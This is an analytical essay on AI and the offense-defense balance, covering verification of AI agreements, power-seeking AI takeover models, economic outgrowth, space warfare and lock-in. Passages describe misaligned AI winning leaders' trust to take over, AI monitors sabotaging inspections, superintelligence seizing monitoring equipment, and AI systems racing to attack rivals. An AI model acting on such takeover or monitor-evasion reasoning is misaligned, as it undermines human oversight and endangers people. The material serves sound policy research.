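Persuasion is the hardest domain to judge. A state could use it to weaken a rival, but would still need people willing to take orders from abroad. An AI system that already advised a government and ran its ministries would need much less, because the government's own staff and police would carry out its instructions. The discussion *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* includes a challenge to Buterin to describe a world in which misaligned AI systems have won the trust of political and corporate leaders but still fail to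 take over. The challenger expects him to struggle to explain how people build tools that resist the systems' persuasion. This worry is fair if the people building the tools depend on the same AI systems, but weaker if several independent developers can check each other's work.

So the rule applies poorly to conquest by states, because a state that wins in cyberspace or biology still has to govern a hostile country or frighten it into obedience. It applies much better to mass killing by small groups, which don't need to hold territory and may not care about retaliation.

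## Transparency and verification in place of defensive advantage

A state that can't block an attack might still be safe if it sees the preparations early enough. It could disperse its weapons, build more of them, call on allies or threaten to retaliate. Transparency can therefore replace a defensive advantage only for states that have some useful response to a warning.

Transparency can show that a state's forces are suited only to defense, which eases the security dilemma, as Jervis argued. It can also reveal a violation or an attack in time for others to respond.

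### Showing that forces are defensive

AI is poorly suited to the first function. Nearly every technology has both civilian and military uses. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit costly military competition but don't want to give up valuable civilian uses. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe place AI in an arms control "dead zone". Nuclear technology needs distinctive facilities that outsiders can observe, but military and civilian AI often work in exactly the same way. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets.

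Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI recognizable instead of limiting AI in general. A "cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for military systems, such as watermarks or separate hardware. Companies might join because governments would pay more for approved systems and because companies outside the cartel could lose access to large markets. This could work for products that companies sell openly. But a government planning a surprise attack could run military software on hardware labeled civilian, so its rivals would still need a way to catch violations.

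### When cheating doesn't pay

Suppose a state gains 100 by secretly breaking an agreement if nobody notices, but loses 400 if it is caught. If its chance of getting caught is p, it can expect

100 × (1 − p) − 400 × p = 100 − 500p

which is negative once p exceeds 20 percent. Inspectors could therefore miss most violations and still deter them. False alarms make this harder. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 10 percent of the time, and it then loses the same 400, p must exceed 28 percent, because honesty has become costly too.

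People in computer security often describe a defender's dilemma, in which the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. An argument published online in 2026 reverses this and applies it to rivals who could cooperate or cheat. In the "attacker's dilemma", a cheat must stay hidden through every stage of its plan, while the defender has to notice only once. Larger plots are more exposed because any participant could reveal them. If each participant independently has a 2 percent chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 10 percent with five participants, 33 percent with twenty and 98 percent with two hundred. In the example above, the plot would be worth the risk with five participants but not with twenty.

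The argument draws on cryptography. Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries* studies how people who don't trust one another can calculate something from their private data without revealing it. Earlier work had mostly assumed either that everyone follows the rules or that a cheat will do anything. Aumann and Lindell added the covert adversary, who is willing to cheat but doesn't want to be caught. In their basic method, one side prepares two scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens one at random to check it before using the second. A cheat who has altered one copy is caught half the time, or 90 percent of the time if there are ten copies and nine are opened.

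The deterrence factor, ε, is the guaranteed chance of catching a cheat. It has to be measured as a share of the occasions on which someone cheats, because a party that cheats in only 1 percent of cases can't be caught in more than 1 percent of all cases, however good the method is. The same is true of treaties, where years without a discovery may mean that inspections work or only that nobody has tried to cheat.

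A party caught cheating may also deny it. *Calling Out Cheaters* extends the method so that whoever detects cheating receives a certificate that proves it to outsiders without revealing private data. Nobody can forge a certificate to frame an innocent party. If such proof raised the cheater's loss from 400 to 1,900, a 5 percent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating.

Cheating is much harder to deter when the prize is large. If a state could dominate all the others by cheating undetected, and it values this at 10,000, the chance of detection must exceed 96 percent to deter it. A state might also expect to become so strong that nobody could punish it afterwards.

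### Seeing it in time

Detection deters only if others can still act on it, which gives a condition about timing:

time to detect + time to respond < time the attack or breakout takes

Breakout time is the time from the start of a violation until the forbidden capability is ready to use. Response time includes the time governments spend arguing about the evidence.

The naval treaties between the world wars met this condition easily. Coe and Vaynman (2019) point out in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers would have reported a violation long before the ship was ready. But factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to military ones, and the great powers never agreed to limit air forces.

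The two conditions can be combined by counting only the detections that leave time to respond. Suppose monitors have a 5 percent chance each month of discovering a secret project that takes twelve months, and other states need six months to respond. Discovery is then useful only in the first six months, and the chance of it in that time is 26 percent, enough to deter the cheat in the first example. If AI helps the project finish in nine months, three useful months remain, the chance falls to 14 percent, and cheating becomes worthwhile. If the project finishes in six months, other states can't respond in time even if they detect it immediately.

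### What inspectors might learn

A state that wants to prove its honesty can invite inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman explain that states often refuse because an inspection that shows whether a military base contains forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Suppose inspectors must visit thirty sites to deter cheating. If the inspected state can safely show them only twenty, no deal will work, even if both sides would prefer one to an arms race.

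Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections, especially of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the security office that guarded him. Inspectors had good reason to examine that office, which had also been responsible for hiding the weapons programs. But Saddam had reason to fear inspections, because the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding something, and the United States invaded in 2003.

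The United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept them itself. Its negotiators later proposed a sensor at a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. This proposal and a Soviet reassessment of the risks made inspections acceptable to both sides.

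In Coe and Vaynman's model, an arms control deal is always possible if monitoring reveals no other secrets, no matter how fast a state could arm. If cheating is visible at once, the other side is no worse off than in an open arms race, and both sides save money until one cheats. This is compatible with the timing condition, because a state that is no worse off than in an arms race can still be in danger.

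The tradeoff could be severe for AI. An inspector with full access to a data center might learn how to steal the models running there or find out what the armed forces use them for. Even a register of chip locations would give a rival a list of targets.

### A monitor that answers only yes or no

AI could ease the tradeoff by carrying out inspections. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests that an AI system could read a laboratory's code and experiment records and report only whether they contained forbidden research. A human inspector would remember some of the code, but the two sides could erase the AI system's records after each inspection. Coe and Vaynman had considered a neutral monitor that reports only whether states comply, and warned that states might suspect it of bias or fear that a rival had infiltrated it.

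An AI monitor would raise similar suspicions. The inspected state would want to know that only the agreed answer could get out, while the inspecting state would want to know that the system had seen all the real code and that nobody had tampered with it. Scher adds that the system might be too easy to trick, lack the necessary skill, or try to sabotage the inspection.

Both sides would therefore need to examine the software and the machine it runs on. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, proposes simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in ordinary data centers, together with a separate data center that both sides have verified and that can process secret information without revealing it. It estimates that this could be possible within a few years if governments made a serious effort. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted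 Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the data going into and out of a group of AI chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. Someone would still have to check the recordings against the rules.

The two sides could test monitoring devices much as Aumann and Lindell test calculations. If one side supplies ten devices and the other takes apart nine at random, a single altered device has a one in ten chance of ending up in use. This works only if taking a device apart would reveal the alteration, which is hard to guarantee for modern chips.

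Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a lot if the inspecting side may ask anything it likes. Twenty answers can distinguish about a million possibilities, so the two sides would need to fix the questions in advance. They would also need a procedure for handling a "no", because the accused state would probably say that the monitor had made a mistake.

### Proposals for AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) focuses on finding the chips. The table combines both papers' assessments with Scher's.

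| Method | Readiness | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking new chips from the factory | Feasible now, because there are few suppliers | Misses chips already sold |
| Security features inside chips | Some exist, but not strong enough to stop a state | A supplier could hide a back door, and old chips may need replacing |
| Devices that record data passing between chips | Needs more research | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
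| Sensors that measure power use | Laboratory tests | Different kinds of work can look alike |
| Inspections at short notice | Precedent in the chemical weapons treaty | May expose secrets, and nobody has used the treaty right |
| Whistleblowers | Ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Ready | People can lie |
| National intelligence | In use | Hard to prove findings to others |

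Combining several imperfect verification methods can make detection likely. If six methods each had a 30 percent chance of catching a violation, and the results were independent, the combined chance would be 88 percent. That would be more than enough to deter the cheat who gains 100, but not the one who hopes to dominate the world. A careful state would try to defeat all six at once, so the real figure would be lower.

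Chip tracking is promising because only a few firms can make advanced chips. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the chips' finest features, and three firms make the fast memory the chips need. Finding the chips already in use is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think most of the rest are traceable, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

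Power sensors are at a much earlier stage. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tries to check what a chip is doing from the electric current it draws, using measurements from an NVIDIA H200, an advanced AI chip. The method is far from ready to monitor a hundred thousand chips whose owner wants to deceive inspectors. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power readings alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

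Verification methods that rely on people need no new technology. Scher suggests paying whistleblowers, as the US financial regulator does. It gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A scientist in a secret state project would also need asylum, probably for their whole family.

Political agreement is less advanced than the technical proposals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees. The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's* notes that American regulation doesn't require this. In China, regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but outside evaluators have no right to stay in a laboratory while it develops a model. Shih, Song and colleagues' *US-China Verification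 of Frontier AI* (November 2026), a joint paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, covers what the two countries could verify.

In the same month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how this will work. The promise would be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner could change which kind it is with a software update. *Verification for International AI Governance* also predicts that rules on AI in weapons and other mobile devices will be much harder to verify than rules on data centers.

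### What monitoring could miss

Small projects are the most obvious gap in verification. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data center with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip, uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that satellites can see. One classifier of satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed every one below it. A center with a tenth of that computing power has the kind of cooling found on hotels and hospitals, and one with a hundredth fits in a 12-meter container. Even a center equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape notice if its owner is trying to hide it.

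Some proposals would cover far smaller groups of chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would require monitoring of any group of chips above 16 H100s. It acknowledges that states may struggle to detect a secret project even with all their intelligence services. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* expresses more confidence that monitors would catch an operation that spread its training over many sites. Both views are plausible, because a distributed operation needs many chips and a network to connect them, while a single laboratory can do without either.

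Much AI research needs very little computing power. Scher cites a finding that researchers developed about half of the new methods behind two leading models with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no way to find every group of chips that small. But many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and a cheater would need many more chips to use a new method at full scale. If the cheater tried to use a large monitored data center, inspectors could notice that the training code contained an unpublished method.

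Limiting hidden chips also slows a breakout. If a forbidden system would take one year to train on a million chips, it would take about ten years on 100,000. Monitors with a 5 percent chance each month of finding the project would almost certainly find it before training finished. Better algorithms would weaken this protection by reducing the computation needed.

Whistleblowers will also become less useful if AI systems take over the research. A project that once needed two hundred people might need five, and by the earlier calculation the yearly chance that someone reports it would fall from 98 percent to 10 percent. Scher expects a secret project would then need computing power but few human experts.

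Software leaves even less to find, because a stolen model fits on a few disks and a state can prepare a cyberattack on ordinary computers. Victims may also notice an attack without learning who launched it. If they detect 60 percent of attacks but identify the attacker in only a quarter of those cases, the chance of punishment is 15 percent, which is too low to deter the cheat in the first example.

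A superintelligent system could defeat verification by hiding factories underground or in space, inventing a weapon that inspectors would not recognize, or taking control of the monitoring equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concedes that equipment able to resist highly capable AI may be very difficult to build. Verification therefore has a better chance of working if it begins before such systems exist, while inspectors only have to find data centers and the people who run them.

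## Leads, growth and expansion into space

Cheap, effective defenses don't help a power whose rival attacks before it has built them. This matters most when one power is ahead. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this problem with two AI systems that both seek power. Each goes through a "takeoff", which ends when it is acting on its own and can plan an attack or a defense. The lag is the time between the start of the first system's takeoff and the start of the second's.

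The leader can attack after its takeoff plus the time it needs to prepare. The rival's defense is ready after the lag, its own takeoff and the time it needs to defend. The model assumes that both takeoffs last equally long, so they cancel out, and the leader becomes the only power if

time to attack < lag + time to defend

In this model, an attack permanently disables any rival without a defense, and a finished defense stops every later attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein work through two examples. The three numbers are averages, all in the same unit of time, such as days.

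| Lag | Time to attack | Time to defend | Lag + time to defend | Chance that one power wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 | 3 | 63 | Almost 100% |
| 15 | 30 | 3 | 18 | About 0.3% |

The chances come from treating each time as uncertain and normally distributed. With the shorter lag, the attack takes on average 12 units longer than the lag and the defense together. The standard deviations are 3 for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defense, so the standard deviation of the difference is

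√(3² + 3² + 1²) ≈ 4.4

The leader wins only if the difference falls about 2.8 standard deviations from its average, which happens about three times in a thousand.

Defense is faster than attack in both examples. But with a lag of 60, the rival would lose even if its defense took no time, because the leader attacks long before the rival finishes its takeoff. Faster defense can save the rival only if the lag is shorter than the time to attack.

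### How long the lag might be

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best models. The UK AI Security Institute has put the lag in cyber abilities at four to seven months. If a rival needed one month to build its defenses, a four-month lag would leave it safe from any attack that took more than five months to prepare. A seven-month lag would raise that threshold to eight months.

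These figures are rough stand-ins for the lag in the model. They show when one AI system catches up with another on tests, which is different from being ready to attack or defend. The actual lag could be only weeks if the leader's closest rival is another company with a closed model, or longer if the leader has a much better model that it hasn't released. Even an accurate figure for 2026 might mislead, because AI systems that did most AI research could make as much progress in four months as people now make in several years.

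Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss an example from Bostrom. Suppose an AI system takes nine months to go from human level to the point where it mostly improves itself, and three more to become strongly superintelligent. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system began mostly improving itself. The simple model leaves out this gap in capability, because it includes only the lag and the times to attack and defend. Bostrom's view seems more realistic, since a leader far more capable than its rival should need less time to defeat it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest that a later version of the model could make the chance of success depend on each side's capability.

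### More rivals and less certainty

To become the only power, the leader must defeat every rival before that rival has built a defense. Suppose an attack takes 25 weeks and each rival needs 10 weeks to build a defense. A rival 10 weeks behind the leader is ready after 20 weeks and survives. Rivals 20 and 40 weeks behind would be ready only after 30 and 50 weeks, so the leader defeats both, and two powers remain. Attacking several rivals at once would also divide the leader's resources and slow each attack.

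A system that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself. For example, it might be sure that the gap is six months but think it equally likely to be leading or trailing. If it is trailing and has prepared to attack instead of defend, its attack will probably come too late, and it will have no defense when the leader strikes. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend keeping AI systems uncertain about one another's progress.

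This conflicts with the case for inspections, which could show a leader that it is safely ahead. The conflict comes from the model's assumption that AI systems can't settle their disputes by bargaining. If no agreement would hold, information about relative strength mainly helps the leader choose when to attack. Inspections are therefore better suited to states that can keep agreements than to AI systems that can't.

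Whether the leader attacks also depends on what it would lose if the attack failed. If it would lose nothing, it might as well attack whenever it has any chance of success. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein mention retaliation and the loss of trade as possible consequences of failure, and think it may be easier to influence such incentives than to change the lag itself.

### Outgrowing rivals without attacking them

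A power can also become dominant without attacking anyone. An offense-defense balance of 3:1 protects a state only until a rival has more than three times its resources. If two powers start out equal but one keeps growing faster, it can eventually pass that threshold.

| Yearly growth of the leader and its rival | Time until the leader has three times as much | Time until it has ten times as much |
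|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | About 24 years | About 50 years |
| 100% and 50% | About 4 years | About 8 years |

A power that grows more slowly than its rival could spend the same share of its income on defense every year and still lose its protection, even if no new weapon made attack easier.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains why a leader might keep growing faster. Large and small economies can grow at the same rate today, in which case the ratio between them stays constant. But if AI systems and robots could do all the work, a country could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output. Growth would speed up as the economy got larger, so the largest economy would grow fastest. The essay illustrates this with the formula

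Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k determines how much a larger economy speeds up growth.

For example, let k be 0.001, and suppose country A starts with an output of 60 and country B with 40. After ten years A has 150 and B has 67. After twelve and a half years A has 240 and B has 80, so a 3:1 balance no longer protects B. After fifteen years A has 600 and B has 100. A small lead becomes a large one, as it does when decisiveness is high in Hirshleifer's model, but here it does so without any fighting. Under the formula, A's output would become infinite before the end of the seventeenth year, so something must slow its growth before then. If it slows early enough, B could still catch up.

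### What could stop a leader

Trade is one obstacle to a country outgrowing all the others. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a bloc three times as large. According to Forethought, a country would therefore need more than half of world output to outgrow the others. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies already produce more than half.

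No country is self-sufficient, so cutting off trade would be expensive. Advanced chips, for instance, require suppliers in many countries. But if a break in trade reduced every country's output by two thirds, each country's share of world output would stay the same. A leading country whose economy doubled every year would recover in less than two years, and might accept that loss in exchange for permanent dominance.

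Forethought finds technological diffusion a more convincing obstacle, because copying a technology is easier than inventing it. Japan and China grew quickly by adopting technology developed elsewhere. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the leading country. If American AI systems taught German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, the American companies would make money, but the robots would be in Germany. To prevent this, the US government would have to stop American companies from making profitable sales.

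Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop diffusion. It thinks this would most likely happen if the United States and its allies extended their export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power in the leading country might also try.

In the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, a commenter argues that secrets will be much easier to keep once AI systems do the research, because no human employees will know enough to leak them. The commenter thinks even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strict embargo. The claim about secrecy is plausible for research, but a country that sold robots abroad could not stop its customers from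 taking them apart.

Countries might also refuse to join a bloc for fear that some of its members would later exclude them. Forethought imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. If 51 of them form a trading bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. People who expected this might refuse to join. The risk would be lower for a bloc with a strong shared ideology, or for a single country whose government could prevent a split.

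Forethought's analysis leaves out military responses. Rivals that saw themselves falling behind might try to sabotage the leader. A nuclear power might survive even with a tiny share of the world economy, but it would depend completely on its second-strike force because it could no longer afford to match anything else the leader built.

Unclaimed resources in space could make a lead much larger. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a country that captured even a small part of the rest would have far more energy than any country has now. Whether this turns a lead into dominance depends on how countries divide the resources. A country with 60 percent of world output that took 60 percent of them would only preserve its lead, but if it could take more than 90 percent by getting there first, a modest lead on Earth would be enough for dominance.

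A commenter on *3 stages of competition for the long term future* doubts that anyone could quickly take over the asteroid belt, arguing that today's research is as far from a self-replicating factory in space as a medieval blacksmith was from a gigafactory. This is a good reason to doubt a takeover within a year or two, but a weaker reason to doubt one several decades from now, particularly if AI systems do the engineering.

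### War between galaxies

If several powers settle space, distance may protect them from one another. Millidge imagines a war between two civilizations, one controlling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light-years away. He assumes that both have invented everything useful and that nothing travels faster than light. Rob Wiblin presents Millidge's argument in a talk for 80,000 Hours and describes three kinds of weapon the attacker could use.

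A laser gives no warning, because no signal can arrive before the beam. By Millidge's figures, a laser powered by a whole galaxy's energy could blow Earth apart in about a thousandth of a second. But an attacker 2.5 million light-years away sees its target as it was 2.5 million years ago, and the beam takes another 2.5 million years to arrive. The beam could hit a star or planet, which moves predictably, but would probably miss a habitat that had changed course at random. The table shows how far a habitat would drift from its expected position, ignoring gravity, if it changed its speed by one meter per second just after the attacker saw it.

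| Distance to the target | Time from sighting to impact | Distance from expected position |
|---|---|---|
| 4 light-hours, about as far as Neptune | 8 hours | 29 kilometers |
| 4 light-years, about as far as the nearest star | 8 years | 250,000 kilometers |
| 2.5 million light-years, as far as Andromeda | 5 million years | 160 billion kilometers |

Projectiles moving at close to the speed of light could steer toward a target as they approached. But if they traveled at 90 percent of the speed of light, a defender that saw the launch would have more than 250,000 years of warning. The defender could also push them slightly off course instead of destroying them, because space is so empty that they would then probably hit nothing.

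An invasion fleet would be even easier to stop. It would have to slow down on arrival, which would take a great deal of energy and make it visible for thousands of years. It would face an enemy with an entire galaxy's industry nearby, while its own supplies were millions of light-years away.

Millidge concludes that an attacker would usually lose more in a war than it could gain. The exceptions are wars in which the attacker hates its rival enough to accept the losses or the defender hasn't prepared. Preparing means spreading out over billions of moving habitats. But minds that occupy a small space can think faster because signals travel between their parts sooner, so a civilization that wanted to think or grow as fast as possible might choose to stay compact, even though that would make it easier to destroy.

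An anonymous critique, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, disputes much of the physics but accepts that the conclusion is probably right. It says, for example, that pushing a million-tonne projectile off course would take about 10²⁰ joules, much more than the gentle nudge Millidge describes. But accelerating such a projectile to 90 percent of the speed of light takes about 10²⁶ joules, so the defender would still use only about a millionth as much energy as the attacker.

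The critique's objection to the assumption that rivals are equal is more serious. Even if defenders have the advantage between equals, they may not have it in a war between a mature civilization and one that has only just left its home planet. The older civilization could destroy the younger one's planets, which move predictably, before the younger one had time to spread out.

Undiscovered physics could also overturn the argument. Millidge accepts that faster-than-light travel would, and he leaves out espionage and most other ways of defeating an enemy from within. His conclusion is therefore about what known weapons could do, and relying on it for billions of years would be rash.

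Even if the physics is right, the argument applies only to territory that somebody already holds. Wiblin expects whoever settles a galaxy first to keep it, so a relatively brief race for unclaimed galaxies might permanently decide who owns them. Strong defenses would make that race more important, because a power that lost it could not take the territory later. Rivals might fight over who leaves first, even though none would fight over a settled galaxy.

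That fight would probably begin inside our solar system, where Millidge thinks defense has much less of an advantage. As the table shows, a habitat near Neptune could move only a few dozen kilometers before a laser reached it. If one power won there, its descendants could settle many galaxies without human rivals, and distance would then protect only that power's colonies.

### Permanent rule inside secure powers

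Security against conquest could also keep a power from changing. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI as capable as people could let an institution pursue the same goals for millions of years. A government could train AI systems to understand and enforce its constitution, then put them in charge of the army and the police. It could store copies in many places so that no local disaster would destroy them all. It could also periodically restart the original systems and have them check whether later ones still had the same goals.

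Governments have changed because foreigners invaded or influenced them, leaders died, new technologies favored new values, or their own people rebelled. AI could weaken most of these causes. AI soldiers and police loyal to the constitution would not join a coup, and an AI ruler would not die of old age. But aging may matter less than expected. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis suggesting that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer without aging.

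Watching the population could also become affordable. Finnveden and colleagues consider assigning one AI system to watch each person, though they think a stable regime would probably need much less surveillance. In 2022, renting computers with roughly the processing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour, or about $88,000 a year for each person watched. If the price fell a hundredfold, the yearly cost per person would be under $900.

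Their main argument is about an institution that dominates the whole world and so has no foreign enemies. But in discussing alien civilizations, they add that occupied territory could also stay locked in if nobody could threaten it. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) similarly argues that a country could fix its own institutions permanently without ruling the world, provided it kept its share of global power. A strong enough defensive advantage could help by preventing outsiders from interfering. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* extends this to space, where the first owners of star systems might be able to hold them indefinitely.

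Competition could still force a secure power to change. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government could use slow, inefficient AI systems if they were easier to control, because it could forbid better ones. One power among several might not have that choice, because if it refused every new technology that threatened its constitution, its rivals might outgrow it until they could overcome its defenses. Permanent rule within each of several powers is therefore most likely if defense is so strong that falling behind is harmless, which is also when the powers are most secure.

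Foreign countries can also influence a regime without using force. Finnveden and colleagues mention the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. A defensive advantage would leave such examples in place. But they might have little effect on AI officials that had no wish to live differently, or on citizens who weren't allowed to hear about other countries.

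It is also uncertain whether anyone could build AI systems whose goals stayed fixed for so long. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate drift in its goals if it tried, but they say they can't rule out every cause. Some governments might choose to fix only a few rules, such as free elections and basic rights, and leave everything else open to change.

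If their fates are fairly independent, ten secure powers are much less likely to all become permanent tyrannies than a single world government is to become one. But if two of the ten became tyrannies, their people could not count on the other eight to free them, because the defenses that kept all ten safe would also protect the tyrants.

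## A central authority or better defenses

If a new technology made mass killing easy, people could try to stop anyone from misusing it or try to defend themselves against it. Stopping all misuse would need somebody with authority over everyone who might use the technology. Defenses could leave many independent powers in place, but only if engineers can build good enough ones in time.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

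In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and Bostrom thinks this was luck. For example, a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

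His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The condition has three features:

- States can't watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime.
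- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

The condition is broader than anarchy among states because it also includes each state's limited control over its own people. Bostrom describes four ways a technology could be disastrous under this condition.

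| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small groups can cause mass destruction. | Homemade nuclear bombs | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong reasons to do something catastrophic. | A nuclear first strike that the victim can't answer | Global governance |
| 2b | Many people each do slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe. | Much more severe global warming | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
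| 0 | Careful people cause a catastrophe by accident. | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, if everyone else is cautious too |

A race to build superintelligent AI could belong to type 2a, since a leading developer might release an unsafe system to avoid losing its lead to a more reckless competitor.

Bostrom considers milder remedies and finds them inadequate for type 1. Deterrence doesn't work on people who accept being caught. Persuading dangerous people to change would also help little. He thinks halving their number might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many attackers a catastrophe would require. If it could be anything from one to a million, with each tenfold range equally likely, halving the number of willing attackers lowers the risk by about five percentage points, since a factor of two covers only a twentieth of that range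 on a logarithmic scale.

This leaves policing that stops attacks before they happen. In Bostrom's most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, AI systems interpret the recordings, and officers respond to anything suspicious. He estimates that if this cost $140 per person each year, it would take less than 1 percent of world output. Global governance would also be needed, because one country that refused to police its people could endanger all the others.

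Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true. He also leaves open whether such powerful institutions would be desirable overall.

### World government and narrower monopolies

Preventing these disasters would not require a world state. Bostrom writes that a single superpower would be enough if it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. An authority could also control one dangerous technology and leave taxes, schools and most laws to existing governments. The Baruch Plan of 1946, which the United States proposed and the Soviet Union rejected, would have put nuclear energy under international control in this way.

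How narrow such a monopoly can be depends on the technology. Inspectors can control plutonium by watching fairly few facilities, but they would have to search every home to control glass and batteries.

An online forum post about concentrated power proposes a monopoly over the most advanced AI. Its writer expects such AI to make very destructive weapons cheap and sees no way to defend against all of them. Deterrence would fail once too many people had the weapons. The writer therefore expects the United States and China to take over their leading laboratories and prevent anyone else from building comparable systems. Other people could still use AI for purposes such as developing medicines, but only in versions that the two governments had made unable to design weapons.

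This supposedly narrow monopoly would give its owner broad power. AI might soon do much of the work in every industry and army, so whoever decided which AI systems others could have would also have great influence over their wealth and security, far more than a monopoly on uranium enrichment gives its owner.

The forum writer accepts that everyone else would be at the mercy of the two governments, but thinks most people would probably live well anyway. If AI made the world economy a thousand times larger, a tenth of a percent of its output would equal everything the world produces today. A few rulers who cared slightly about others could therefore make everyone rich. The writer adds that less generous rulers could not push the generous ones aside, because the generous ones could threaten to retaliate with terrible weapons of their own.

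The point about wealth is sound, but it does not bear on whether people could correct their rulers' mistakes. The point about retaliation depends on several rulers having the weapons and deterring one another. This arrangement is a small version of pluralism, and it would give no protection if one ruler gained control of the whole monopoly.

### The danger of setting up an authority

Bostrom lists serious objections to his own remedies. Surveillance could help despots prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority control everyone's private life. A world government could also make its errors permanent, as he had warned about singletons. In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin adds that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He thinks militaries are the most likely cause of an AI catastrophe, and expects governments to exempt their militaries from safety rules.

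Waiting until the need is obvious would avoid some of these drawbacks. But Bostrom warns that the world might have only hours or days between the discovery of a type 1 technology and its use, while a surveillance system would take years to build. Governments could build one in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because a later government could switch it on. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each use would be one safeguard. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a much worse one built in a panic. But the careful system might also make the worse one easier to build.

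Trying to create a central authority could itself start a war. Buterin criticizes a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead in AI and then force China to accept limits. If China expected this plan to work, it would have a strong reason to attack before the lead became decisive, as in Powell's account of preventive war.

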